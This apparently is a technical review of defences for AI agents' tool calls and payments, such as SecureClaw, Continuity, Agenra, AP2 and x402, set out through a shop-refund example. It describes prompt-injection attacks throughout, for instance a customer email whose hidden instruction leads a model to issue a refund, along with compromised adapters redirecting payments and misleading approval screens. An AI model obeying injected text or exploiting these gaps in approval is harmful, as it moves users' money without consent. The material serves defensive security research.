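Request binding limits what a client can do with the shop's systems, but not what data it can read from them. If the contractor's SDK has read a customer's bank details, the employee can copy them, and refusing a later payment won't undo the leak. SecureClaw therefore has a second mechanism for data that the runtime requests.

When a tool returns something confidential, the gateway keeps the original and gives the runtime a *reference ID*, which Ma and Schmid also call a handle:

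`ID = HMAC-SHA256(k_handle, nonce || session || object)`

The double bars mean that the gateway joins the three values together. "Object" is the name of the stored item, so the ID isn't computed from the secret and reveals nothing about it. The model can put the ID into a later tool call in place of the real value, which the executor fills in at the time of payment. Each ID works only for one caller and session, for a limited time, and at destinations the gateway has listed.

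A model can't plan much with bare IDs, so the gateway usually adds a short summary. In Ma and Schmid's example, the summary of an invoice gives the vendor, the amount (4,200 dollars) and the due date (Friday). Fixed rules limit each summary to eight items per list and 512 characters per text field. A hostile client can read everything in the summary. To see how much summaries reveal, Ma and Schmid compared 122 pairs of documents that differed in a single secret. In 35 pairs the summaries differed too, mainly when the secret was in a subject line, a short list or the opening text of a message.

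The SecureClaw paper measures leaks with AgentLeak, a benchmark that looks for confidential data in an agent's final answer, in messages between agents and in their shared memory. Without a defence, data leaked in 94% of 496 attacked scenarios. With SecureClaw, it leaked in 16 (3.2%), 15 of them in the final answer. With Faramesh, the rate stayed at 94%, as expected, because Faramesh never handles the data.

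A smaller experiment on 24 attacked scenarios tested the two mechanisms separately. With the executor but no reference IDs, secrets got into messages between agents in five scenarios and into memory in two. With reference IDs but no executor, no secrets got into either.

The gateway can hide only the fields it recognises as confidential. Protected values leaked in 18 of 496 scenarios when Ma and Schmid made it miss 1% of these fields at random, and in 85 when it missed 20%. Hiding up to 20% of the harmless fields by mistake caused no leaks and hardly affected the agent's work, so an operator should hide a field when in doubt.

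For the refund, the shop would have to receive customers' emails itself and pass them on through the gateway. If customers write directly to the contractor, the contractor already has their data in full.

### Attacks on the permit itself

Ma and Schmid acted as a hostile runtime in 29 hand-made scenarios. In 25 of them, they altered the permit, the request, the caller, the session, the time or the record of use, and the executor refused every one. It accepted the other four, which were legitimate requests. Some of the 25 apply only to an optional version of SecureClaw in which two servers share the policy decision.

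A separate test tried four payments: one with the amount raised from $100 to $10,000, one with a changed recipient, one with a forged permit and one that repeated an old payment. The executor refused all four. With its checks switched off, all four went through.

These tests are good evidence that the program follows the protocol, but the people who designed the defence also chose the attacks, so the tests aren't a representative sample of the attacks it might face. None of the listed scenarios includes two copies of a permit arriving at the same moment, which is when a faulty record of used permits would most likely fail.

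Trials by Kodathala and colleagues add some independent support for the method, though not for SecureClaw itself. In 27,108 scripted trials with fully compromised agents, their gateway stopped every substitution and replay when it bound approvals to the exact request. Without binding, all the substitutions and replays succeeded.

### Results on prompt injection

Ma and Schmid also used two benchmarks in which attacks target the model. Their version of Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 2,000 attacked tasks, 400 for each of five styles of injected instruction. AgentDojo has agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In 629 of its cases, the data the agent reads contains an attacker's instructions, and another 97 cases have no attack.

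| | No defence | Faramesh | SecureClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASB: attacks that succeeded | 91.7% | 0% | 0% |
| ASB: tasks completed | 0.9% | 3.7% | 88.9% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 31.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 47.2% | 47.7% | 56.6% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | 70.1% | 60.8% | 60.8% |

SecureClaw stopped all 2,000 attacks in ASB and all but four in AgentDojo. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 68 for the undefended agent, though with so few tasks, chance may account for part of the difference. A shop could accept the lower completion rate for refunds, where a clerk can handle the failures, but it would annoy people who use an agent for everyday office work.

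The agent completed so many ASB tasks partly because SecureClaw helps it recover from a refusal. The executor returns a general reason and a safe next step, such as drafting a message for someone to confirm. On a sample of 50 tasks, this feedback raised the share completed from 70% to 86%, and no attack succeeded with or without it.

The comparison with Faramesh is less conclusive than it appears in the table. Ma and Schmid ran Faramesh's own core program but wrote the connectors and policies themselves. Faramesh's 22.9% on AgentDojo may therefore reflect those policies as much as its design.

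A stricter system can do better on security alone. CaMeL, which runs an agent's plan in an interpreter that tracks where data may go, allowed none of the 629 attacks in an adapted version, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

Most of these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from July 2024. Ma and Schmid repeated the ASB test with four other models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.6-Luna, and again no attack succeeded in 2,000 tasks per model. This is plausible because the executor makes the same checks whichever model wrote the request. The AgentDojo results are less certain to hold for other models, because an attack there can succeed through a request that the policy permits, and a more capable model might find more such requests. Ma and Schmid report full AgentDojo runs only for GPT-4o-mini, with one standard family of injected instructions.

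A policy check took about 15 milliseconds on average, or 149 when two servers shared the decision. These times exclude network delay because all the components ran on one computer, and most of the measured requests stopped before the executor acted. Still, the delay is short compared with the half a second to two seconds that Ma and Schmid assume for a model's reply.

The benchmarks provide almost no evidence about human approval. The main ASB run never needed a confirmation, and neither did four further AgentDojo runs that Ma and Schmid checked for this. On AgentLeak, a program supplied the confirmations. It is still unknown whether a supervisor would notice the wrong order number on the screen.

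### A valid permit for the wrong action

In all four attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, the executor carried out exactly the request that the policy engine had allowed, so none of them broke the binding. In three, the policy allowed the type of action but didn't restrict the person or account it was aimed at, so the attacker could choose the target. In the fourth, the agent made a permitted change to the wrong item in a workspace.

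The same can happen with refunds. Suppose the shop's policy lets the contractor refund up to 100 euros on any order without a supervisor. A customer's email contains a hidden instruction to refund 90 euros on order 818, and the model obeys. The gateway adds the correct caller and session, the policy engine allows the request, and the executor pays. The dishonest employee can get the same permit by typing the request, without any injection, because the policy allows the refund in both cases.

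The shop could tighten the policy so that a refund also needs an open complaint from the customer who placed the order. The gateway would have to find that complaint in the shop's own records, because an employee could invent one in the client's message. Every extra condition needs a reliable source of facts and someone to maintain it, and it also blocks some honest requests, such as a refund for a customer who complained by telephone but whose complaint nobody recorded. Ma and Schmid suggest linking an action more closely to the people and objects it concerns, which they think would also let SecureClaw complete some of the ordinary tasks it now fails.

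Sending more requests to a supervisor helps only up to a point. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an inattentive human approver and had an agent send one request after another. Even with limits on the number of requests, the agent got a harmful action approved in 45% to 60% of trials. These rates depend on the simulation's assumptions about how often people overlook things.

A policy decision can also go out of date while the request stays the same. Suppose the supervisor approves the refund at 10:01 and withdraws the approval at 10:02, when the customer finds that the goods weren't broken. At 10:03 the client sends the permit. The amount, the order and the session are unchanged, so the digest matches, and the permit hasn't expired. The eight checks that Ma and Schmid list for the executor don't explicitly include whether someone has withdrawn the approval. The order record's version number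 would reveal a second refund made in the meantime, but withdrawing an approval doesn't necessarily change that record.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found 17 related faults in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all published and since corrected. In 12 of them, the approval never covered the action that ran, which is the problem request binding solves. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten an approved script.

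Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service making a change should check the current approval in the same indivisible step. In one experiment, agents tried to publish software after the owner had withdrawn permission. A service that checked only whether the software and its destination were unchanged published all twelve releases, while a service that also checked the approval published none. The drawback is that the service has to refuse the change if it can't reach whoever records the approvals.

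A short expiry time is a simpler but partial remedy. The five-minute permit for order 881 expires at 10:05, so a withdrawn approval can't do harm after that. A one-minute permit would reduce the risk further, but the supervisor would have less than a minute to read and confirm the request.

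## Continuity and Agenra: permits that cross several components and are used once

SecureClaw's executor accepts a request only if it is identical to the one the policy engine allowed. In larger systems, a request often passes through other components after approval, and some of them have to change it, for example by replacing a merchant's name with an account number. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a system that allows such changes but tries to stop a component from making changes of its own.

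### A merchant's alias and an attacker's account

In Zheng and Yang's counterexample, a policy gateway approves a payment to `alias:merchant:9`, a short name for a merchant. An *adapter* then translates the request into the form the payment service expects. It should replace the alias with the merchant's account number, but an attacker has taken over the adapter, so it writes `bankacct:attacker` instead, signs the result and passes it on.

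Every signature still verifies, because the adapter signed its own message. A list of permitted tools doesn't help either, since the operation is still `payment.transfer`. If the system issues the permit after the adapter's step, the permit will authorize a payment to the attacker's account, and the executor will find that the permit and the request match.

A valid signature shows who produced a message, but not that the key holder was allowed to change the destination or that the new account belongs to the same merchant. Requiring every component to sign again doesn't solve this, because a compromised component can sign any output.

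In the refund example, SecureClaw avoids the problem because the gateway looks up the customer's card before it computes the digest, so no later component has to change the recipient. A shop should probably use this simpler approach wherever it can, but it can't if only a later component knows the account, for instance because another company keeps the directory of merchants.

### A separate witness for the change

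Continuity requires a *transformation witness*, which is a signed statement that a particular change is correct. It has to come from someone other than the component that makes the change. The merchant payment would go through like this:

1. A directory that the operator trusts signs a statement that `alias:merchant:9` stands for a certain account. The statement names the field, the adapter and the task, includes digests of the old and new values, and has an expiry time.
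2. The adapter replaces the alias, attaches the statement, and signs a receipt that covers the request before and after the change.
3. A *verifier*, which is a trusted program outside the adapter, compares the two versions field by field. It makes its own list of changes, so the adapter can't leave one out.
4. For each changed field, the verifier looks for a rule that allows this kind of change and a witness that fits both values. If either is missing, it rejects the request.
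5. When every component's step has passed, the verifier issues a permit for the final version.

The adapter can't produce a witness for the attacker's account because it doesn't have the directory's key. If it attaches a genuine witness for another merchant, the old value doesn't match. Raising the amount also fails, because no rule allows the amount to change at this step.

The verifier also checks that each key belongs to the right component. The adapter's key works only for the adapter's step, so whoever controls the adapter can't use it to start a new request that nobody approved. The first message must come from a trusted entry point, and a separate authority must sign a *root grant* that limits what the task may do. Without the grant, the first message could give the task unlimited powers, and every later component could pass them on correctly.

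A contractor's client SDK could be one of the components in the middle, as long as the shop runs the verifier and the executor. A hostile SDK could then hold requests back, but it couldn't redirect the money.

The directory becomes the weak point. If someone poses as the merchant and gets a false account number into the directory, the witness will still be genuine, but the attacker will get the money. Zheng and Yang therefore count the directory among the parts an operator must trust. They have implemented only one kind of change, replacing an alias. Currency conversion, for example, would need its own rule and trusted source.

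Values from untrusted documents need a similar statement. If the amount comes from an emailed invoice, a trusted checker has to sign a *release* for that exact amount. The amount must also fall within a set range (1 to 20,000 cents in the tests). The release covers the exact amount because an attacker could otherwise swap it for another amount within the range.

### What the permit binds

Continuity's permit has more fields than SecureClaw's, and the executor compares most of them with the current state of affairs immediately before it acts.

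| The permit specifies | The executor checks that |
|---|---|
| The agent and the person it acts for | The caller is that agent |
| The executor that may use it | It is that executor |
| A digest of the final action | The action it is about to carry out has the same digest |
| The task and its root grant | Nobody has revoked the grant or the permit |
| The policy and its version number | The policy is still the current one |
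| An expiry time | The time hasn't passed |
| A nonce | Nobody has used it |
| An idempotency key | No earlier attempt has already produced a result |

The executor takes the caller's identity from outside the permit, so a thief can't use a stolen permit as proof of identity. The permit also contains a digest of all the evidence behind it. If a payment is wrong, an auditor can identify which component changed the destination and which witness justified the change.

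### Results on 32 kinds of fault

Zheng and Yang defined 32 classes of fault, such as a substituted destination, an expired release and a replayed permit. They tested 20 variations of each class in each of four domains (email, payments, software deployment and delegation between agents), for a total of 2,560 attack instances. A program, rather than a language model, produced the requests that an attacker would want, because they assume that the attacker already controls the model.

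Continuity carried out no harmful action in any of the 2,560 instances and completed all 700 legitimate tasks, each of which included a genuine change from an alias to an address. In another 200 tasks, a value from an untrusted source had no release, and Continuity held all 200 for further checks.

The tests included weaker configurations for comparison:

| Configuration | Harmful actions carried out | Combinations of fault and domain stopped, out of 128 |
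|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools | 100% | 0 |
| Policy check at the gateway | 96.9% | 4 |
| Gateway that also checks where values came from | 84.4% | 20 |
| Permit for the final action, with no check on earlier steps | 81.3% | 24 |
| Policy check at the gateway and permit for the final action | 65.6% | 44 |
| Continuity | 0% | 128 |

The strongest incomplete configuration still fails on the merchant payment because the gateway approves the alias, the permit covers the attacker's account, and nothing connects the two.

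These conformance tests show whether a program follows its own rules, not how often real attacks would succeed. The 65.6% is the 84 combinations that this configuration missed, divided by 128. It would be lower if Zheng and Yang had included more replay faults, which this configuration stops. The 20 variations add little, because they differ only in details such as names and amounts. Zheng and Yang founded the security company ZAST.AI, and they wrote the system, the faults and the weaker configurations. They warn against reading the zero as a probability of failure. They didn't model the weaker configurations on any named product, so the 65.6% isn't a result for SecureClaw.

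The tests are more useful for showing what each check contributes. In a smaller run of 128 cases, one for each combination, switching off the check on witnesses let through 8. Switching off the check for revoked grants let through 4, and leaving open a route around the executor let through 24. Switching off the rule against widening a component's authority let through none, because other checks caught the same faults.

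The whole sequence, from the components' changes to the executor's action, took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding the network, the model and permanent storage.

### Agenra: approval of one call

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a policy language and a monitor that checks an agent's tool calls against policies written in it. In the paper's main example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice once. The application can require a reviewer to approve that exact call.

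The agent refers to stored values by handles, as in SecureClaw, and the monitor looks up the contents. An approval covers the operation and each argument's handle and contents. If the agent edits the summary after approval, the monitor refuses to send it. It also refuses if the agent reproduces the summary word for word, because the new copy is a different stored value from the one the reviewer approved. This makes Agenra stricter than SecureClaw, whose digest depends only on the request's contents, but the reviewer has to approve identical text twice.

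When the agent proposes to send the summary, the monitor works in this order:

1. It looks for an unused approval that matches the call. If there is none, it refuses.
2. It applies its other rules, including the limit of one message. If they block the call, the approval stays unused.
3. It marks the approval as used and counts the message against the limit.
4. Only then does it let the mail tool run.

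If the mail tool fails, the approval stays used and the message still counts, because a tool can report an error after the email has left, and restoring the approval would then permit a second email. By contrast, Shivakumar and colleagues ran the quota code of Dyad, an open-source app builder, and found that it gives users back their quota when a message fails. That is reasonable for a quota on free chat messages but would be dangerous for one on refunds.

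### What Agenra's proofs cover

Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of the monitor in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. By their theorem about approvals, every protected call has passed the other rules and used up a matching approval that a reviewer issued earlier in the same task. Each approval leads to at most one local call, even if the tool fails. Lean has checked, among other things, that the core uses up an approval before the call goes out.

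Around the core is an adapter written in Python, which the proofs don't cover. The operator has to trust it to do several things correctly:

- translate the policy into the form that the core uses
- connect each handle to the right stored value
- accept approvals only from the real reviewer
- run exactly the operation and arguments that the core checked
- stop when the core refuses

A bug in any of these can cause a wrong action even if the proof about the core is correct. For example, the core could approve a refund of 150 euros and the adapter could send 1,500 to the payment service. Some agent frameworks also catch errors and continue. If one logs the core's refusal and then runs the tool anyway, the core can't stop it.

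The proofs also assume that the monitor handles one call at a time, which the adapter enforces with a lock, and that the agent's code can't tamper with the monitor. The core runs in a separate process, but the agent reaches it through the Python adapter. Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary there doesn't isolate arbitrary Python code. If Agenra runs on the contractor's computer, the dishonest employee can edit the adapter and skip the core. The proofs would be much more useful to the shop if it ran the monitor on its own server and kept the payment credential there.

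In tests of the mail application, the monitor rejected reused approvals and counted messages even when they failed, which is consistent with the theorem. The trials with live models used an earlier policy without approvals for exact calls, so they provide no evidence about this mechanism.

### A timeout after a refund request

Suppose the contractor's client sends the executor a permit for the 150-euro refund on order 881 and gets no reply within 30 seconds. A single-use permit prevents a second payment with the same permit, but the client still doesn't know whether the refund went through. If it treats the refund as unpaid and requests a new permit, the customer may receive 300 euros.

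An *idempotency key* prevents this. It is an identifier for one intended result, and it stays the same however many attempts are needed. With a key, the retry could go like this:

1. When the supervisor approves the refund, the shop creates the key `refund-881-1` and includes it in the permit.
2. The executor marks the permit as used and records the key as "started" before it contacts the payment service.
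3. The payment service pays. The executor changes the record to "paid", but its reply to the client gets lost.
4. The client asks again and receives a new permit with a new nonce and the same key.
5. The executor finds the key in its records and answers "paid" without paying again.

Continuity treats a retry this way. The key lets the executor distinguish a retry from a genuine second refund, which the shop would give its own key, `refund-881-2`. The table compares the client's options for each possible outcome.

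| What happened | Same permit again | New permit, new key | New permit, same key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request never arrived | Pays once | Pays once | Pays once |
| The executor crashed after recording the attempt, before paying | Refuses | Pays once | Finds "started" and has to investigate |
| The refund went through, but the reply got lost | Refuses | Pays a second time | Returns "paid" |

Even in the first row, a new key is risky because a request that seems lost may only be slow. If it arrives after the second request, the executor will pay both.

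The client shouldn't choose the key. A hostile client could invent a new one for every attempt, and a buggy client might do so by accident if its retry code generates the key. The shop should create the key from its own record of the refund, and the permit's signature should cover the key. The executor should also record which action the key belongs to. Otherwise a request for a different refund with the same key could get the answer "paid" when nobody had paid it.

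The "started" record in the second row is the hardest case, because the executor's own records don't show whether it crashed just before or just after the payment. Continuity's prototype avoids this problem by keeping its records in memory and treating the record and the action as one step. Agenra's theorem is about the number of calls that leave the monitor and doesn't cover what a remote service does with them.

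The executor has to pass the key on to the payment service, which can then recognise a repeated request. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), from a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a common header for sending such keys with web requests that aren't safe to repeat. It was still a draft in October 2026. If the payment service supports neither keys nor lookups of past refunds, the executor can either try again and risk paying twice or stop and leave the decision to a person. For refunds, stopping is usually better, since a late refund is easier to put right than a duplicate.

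### Withdrawn approvals and changed policies

SecureClaw's published checks don't explicitly cover a supervisor who withdraws an approval before the client sends the permit. Continuity's executor checks for revocation just before it acts, so it would refuse a refund whose approval had been withdrawn.

It handles policy changes with a version number that goes up at every change. If the shop lowers the limit for unapproved refunds from 100 euros to 50 at 10:02, a permit issued at 10:01 has the old number, so the executor refuses it. This is safe but crude, because a change to the rules for email would also cancel every unused refund permit under the same policy. That matters little for permits that last five minutes, but if a supervisor approved a refund yesterday for payment today and the policy has changed since, somebody has to approve it again.

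If the supervisor withdraws the approval in the short gap between the executor's check and the payment, the money still moves. To prevent this, the payment service would have to check the approval in the same indivisible step that moves the money, as Santos-Grueiro proposed.

Withdrawals can also interfere with retries. Suppose the refund goes through at 10:01, the reply gets lost, and the supervisor withdraws the approval at 10:02. At 10:03 the client retries. If the executor returns only "approval withdrawn", it will look as if the customer hasn't been paid. The executor should therefore look up the idempotency key first and report the completed payment, even though it would refuse to make a new one.

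Agenra keeps its rules fixed during a task, so a change applies to later tasks. Shivakumar and colleagues found that even a more generous rule can break those tasks. Suppose an agent has a list of two single-use permissions. The first allows a refund on order 882 and the second allows a refund on order 881. The monitor uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either order, a refund on order 881 uses it up. The agent can then no longer make the legitimate refund on order 882, but it can make a duplicate refund on order 881 with the second permission.

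Agenra can check for part of this problem before a new policy takes effect. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes, of which 21 kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and 30 broke at least one. The checker approved all 21 and none of the 30. But it doesn't check whether a new policy is safe. For example, it approved raising the limit on messages to Alice from one to two, which allows a second email if the reviewer approves it.

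### A check in the client's dispatcher

*tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026), an Internet-Draft from August 2026, uses many of the same ideas but puts the check in the client's dispatcher, the code that sends the model's tool calls to the right server. The draft's standing is informal. The IETF's page for it lists no publication stream, and Das is an independent inventor who also has a published patent application on related ideas. A newer version followed on 5 September.

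For each tool call, the dispatcher records the tool, its destination and a digest of the arguments. Before running the tool, it calls `enforce()`, which recomputes the digest from the arguments the tool is about to receive. `enforce()` refuses the call if the digest has changed, if the authorisation is missing, expired or already used, or if it can't finish in time. Otherwise it marks the authorisation as used and allows the call.

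This protects an operator from its own model. Suppose a customer's email tricks the model into requesting a search and a payment together. Approval of the search doesn't extend to the payment, so the dispatcher stops the payment. The server's address is part of the record, so a malicious server can't take over a call by offering a tool with the same name. One dispatcher covers every server the agent uses and can also cover local tools that have no server. None of the servers has to change, so a company could start using it quickly.

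But the payment company in the refund example gains nothing from it. The dishonest employee can delete `enforce()` from the client and send the refund request directly, just as they could delete the governor in Faramesh's SDK-only version.

Das acknowledges that `enforce()` shouldn't count as the final security boundary, and that it gives little protection if the host can reach the tool by another route. One suggested remedy is to move the check and the tool's credentials into a separate process. This would stop a faulty part of the application from skipping the check, but the employee controls that process too if it runs on the contractor's machine. In the September version, Das also warns that using up an authorisation locally doesn't show whether a remote payment happened, and points to idempotency keys and checks at the destination for that.

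The draft allows servers to verify the authorisation themselves, as an optional later improvement. The payment company would need that option, and it would also need the authorisation to come from the shop, because a contractor who can issue authorisations can approve its own refunds.

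## Agent payments: who holds the key that signs consent

When an agent buys something, the merchant and the payment provider must decide whether the user agreed, using evidence that reaches them through a client neither controls. If the user later denies the purchase, a card network or bank may have to judge the dispute from the same evidence. A permit authenticated with a shared-key code, like SecureClaw's, would be weak evidence in such a dispute, so payment designers use digital signatures. These are only as reliable as the control over the signing key.

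Two designs handle the key that signs consent very differently. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 for ordinary purchases, initially with cards. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released x402 in May 2025 to let software pay small amounts for individual web requests.

### What an AP2 mandate contains

*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification released in April 2026, defines two signed records of consent, called *mandates*. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle it.

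AP2's *Agent Authorization* has an example in which a user buys a Holland Lop rabbit for $150. If the user is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The shopping agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a record of it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a digest of the merchant's signed record.
3. The agent sends the drafts to a *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary code controls and no language model can influence. The user reads the details there and approves them, for example with a fingerprint.
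4. The trusted surface returns the signed mandates to the agent.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet company, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant. The merchant checks the signature and compares the digest with its own record, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket.
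7. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt that contains a digest of the mandate they received.

The Payment Mandate for the rabbit has these main fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `transaction_id` | Digest of the merchant's signed basket |
| `payee` | Generic Merchant |
| `payment_amount` | 15,000 cents, USD |
| `payment_instrument` | The payment credential ending in 4444 |

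A hostile client SDK can't raise the amount without invalidating the signature, and it can't use the mandate for another basket because the digest wouldn't match. In a dispute, anyone with the public keys can check the mandates and receipts. AP2 leaves it to others to decide how long companies must keep this evidence and who bears the loss.

### Who signs, and on which device

The user's signature can come from a *user credential*. An issuer, such as the user's bank, gives this credential to the user's wallet app and ties it to a key. The merchant trusts the issuer to ensure that the wallet asks the user before it signs. If the wallet is on the user's phone and the agent runs on another machine, a hostile SDK can send requests to the phone and carry signed mandates back, but it can't sign a mandate itself.

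Alternatively, the agent provider can sign with its own key after asking the user for consent on its trusted surface. This is easier to set up because the user doesn't need a credential beforehand, but every merchant has to decide which agent providers to trust. AP2 requires the provider to prevent the agent from using the key without the trusted surface.

That requirement may be hard to meet. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the trusted surface can be a non-AI part of the shopping agent's own application. If that application runs on a computer the contractor owns, the dishonest employee can edit out the approval screen and ask the provider's server to sign. The server receives the same request it would after a real click, so keeping the key on a server isn't enough if the approval screen is on the client's machine.

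Hosted signing services have the same problem. Dock's *Truvera Enables AP2 Mandate Issuance* advertises a service that creates and signs mandates through MCP. A merchant that relies on these mandates should find out whether an MCP client can trigger a signature without the user separately confirming it.

### The supervisor's phone

AP2's designers expect that others could use mandates for actions besides payments. The shop in the refund example could define a refund mandate and give each supervisor a signing key on a phone:

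1. The contractor's client SDK requests a refund of 150 euros on order 881.
2. The shop's server looks up the recipient and sends the complete request to the supervisor's phone.
3. The phone displays the order, amount and recipient, and signs them after the supervisor unlocks the key with a fingerprint.
4. The contractor's SDK carries the signed mandate to the payment service, which checks it against the supervisor's public key and the refund request.

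The dishonest employee can withhold the mandate but can't forge or alter it. The payment service now has evidence that somebody unlocked that phone and approved this refund, though not that they read the screen.

### What an x402 signature covers

x402 takes its name from HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". Its version 2 dates from December 2025. Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required* traces a paid call to a tool that counts words:

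1. The client calls the tool without paying.
2. The server refuses with status 402 and puts its terms in a header called `PAYMENT-REQUIRED`. They include the price, the currency, the blockchain, the recipient's address and a time limit of 60 seconds.
3. The client picks one of the offered terms, signs a payment authorisation and repeats the call with the authorisation in a `PAYMENT-SIGNATURE` header.
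4. The server verifies the authorisation and has the payment settled. It usually leaves this to a *facilitator*, a company that checks payments and submits them to the blockchain.
5. The server returns the word counts and a `PAYMENT-RESPONSE` header with the payer, the amount and a transaction ID.

In this trace, the signature was real but the settlement was simulated. With a real payment, the client can look up the transaction on the public blockchain instead of relying on the server's report.

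The signature covers these fields:

| Field | Value in the trace |
|---|---|
| `from` | The payer's address |
| `to` | The recipient's address |
| `value` | 1,100 millionths of a USDC, about a tenth of a US cent |
| `validAfter`, `validBefore` | The period in which the payment can take place |
| `nonce` | A random number for this authorisation |

The signature doesn't cover the tool's name, its arguments or the result. The client puts the tool's address in the header, but outside the signature. If a merchant sells two tools at the same price, a payment signed for one could pay for the other unless the server checks. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of substitution among four classes of flaw in x402.

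### Can the client SDK sign without the user?

In x402, the client program can usually sign a payment without asking a person. The Go SDK's documentation on pkg.go.dev lists helper packages that create a signer directly from a private key. A program that uses them has the key, or can at least use it freely. OSS Korea's *x402* (2026), a set of conference slides, describes a payment in six steps. The client checks the server's terms against a policy and then signs, and no step involves a person.

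A user could keep the key in a separate wallet that requires approval for each payment, but this would defeat the purpose of automating payments worth a fraction of a cent.

| Arrangement | Where the signing key is | Can a hostile SDK get a signature without the user? | What limits the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user credential on a phone | The user's wallet app | No, if the phone displays the purchase and asks | The basket and amount on the screen |
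| AP2, agent provider's key | The provider's server | Yes, if the SDK's owner also controls the approval screen | Whatever the provider checks |
| AP2, user absent | With the agent | Yes, within conditions the user signed earlier | Those conditions |
| x402, key in the agent's wallet | With the agent | Yes | The wallet's balance and any outside spending limit |

An x402 signature shows only that somebody used the wallet's key. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a settled payment is effectively irreversible and there is no chargeback. A merchant may therefore not mind who used the key. If the SDK spends money without permission, the wallet's owner bears the loss.

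The owner therefore needs a spending limit that the SDK can't change. Putting only 20 dollars in the agent's wallet is crude, but it works whatever the client does. A separate wallet service that holds the key and enforces a daily limit would also work, and it could apply finer rules, such as a list of permitted recipients. According to API Evangelist, x402 also has a payment scheme called `upto`, in which the payer agrees to a maximum instead of a fixed price. The owner should assume the merchant will charge the maximum.

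### A misleading description before signing

A key on a separate device protects the user only if the screen shows what the key will sign. In AP2's rabbit example, the agent's request contains one object with the text for the confirmation screen and another with the mandates. The first gives the amount as "USD 150.00" and the second as 15,000 cents. The agent writes both, so a hostile SDK could put $150 in the text and $1,500 in the mandate.

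AP2 requires the trusted surface to show the user the mandate's content. A careful wallet would generate its screen from the mandates, or at least refuse to sign if the two differ. The merchant can't check afterwards whether the screen matched the mandates, because it receives only the signed result. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of mismatch among 48 threats to AP2, eight of which it rates as high risk.

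An accurate screen can also mislead the user. In one demonstration, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for at most $50 while the user is away. A malicious merchant claims in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "authorization headroom", and its price tool returns a range from $50 to $80 without naming a recipient. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on who receives the money. Another part of the agent is supposed to warn the user about such changes, but a recent edit to its prompt has made it more lenient, and it gives no warning. The user sees the higher limit described as headroom and approves the mandate. The merchant then charges $80 for the same camera, and every signature is valid.

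Aviv and colleagues suggest changing the trusted surface so that it displays the exact maximum, indicates when the mandate doesn't restrict the recipient, and rejects a maximum above the limit the user set. The last check works only if the trusted surface gets the $50 limit directly from the user, because a hostile SDK can change the limit to $80 if the agent supplies it.

The demonstration shows that the failure is possible but not how common it would be, because the researchers built the test system themselves and the attack needs the lenient prompt. They also assumed that the user would approve the screen and didn't test this with people.

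A seller's description can influence which service a model pays for through x402, even though the payment software has no screen that could mislead a user. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, tested agents that choose from a directory of paid services. When one server's description was written to attract agents, they picked that server up to 71.8% of the time. The wallet then signs a correct payment to a seller the user might never have chosen. A list of permitted recipients prevents this, but it also prevents the agent from discovering new services.

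### Consent given in advance

AP2 version 0.2 lets the user sign an *open mandate*, which sets conditions for a future purchase, and then leave. When the agent finds a suitable basket, it signs a *closed mandate* for that basket with its own key and presents both mandates. The open mandate is tied to the agent's key, like a DPoP token, so a stolen copy is useless without that key.

In AP2's example, the user wants a particular pair of gold sneakers. The open mandates allow one pair, from one merchant, for at most $200, and expire after an hour. The agent buys them for $199. A hostile SDK with the agent's key could buy the sneakers at a bad moment or for the full $200, but it couldn't buy a different product. The merchant checks the conditions on the basket, and the payment companies check those on the payment. They have to refuse if they don't recognise a condition.

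However, a condition has no effect unless the user signed it. In the camera attack, the user had signed no rule about recipients, so the merchant could name any recipient.

AP2 also does little to stop a mandate from being used twice. Suppose the hostile SDK uses the sneaker mandate twice within the hour, for two baskets that each meet the conditions. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to do this unless it has received a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt, but payment companies only "may" reject overlapping mandates. A hostile client controls the shopping agent and can ignore the ban, and the servers that could enforce it don't have to. A credential provider should record each open mandate it has accepted, or the user could pay $398 for two pairs.

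For repeat purchases, the user can sign a total budget and a frequency, such as once a month for a year. AP2 requires a running total to enforce the budget. The credential provider is a good place to keep that total because it receives every Payment Mandate.

The agent and the verifier must also agree on units. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its short example of that condition uses 100.50. If the agent writes 20,000 to mean $200 and the verifier reads it as dollars, the verifier will apply a limit a hundred times too high.

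### Too many requests for approval

Advance consent is partly a response to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. But when one broad mandate replaces twenty requests, a single careless approval can cost more.

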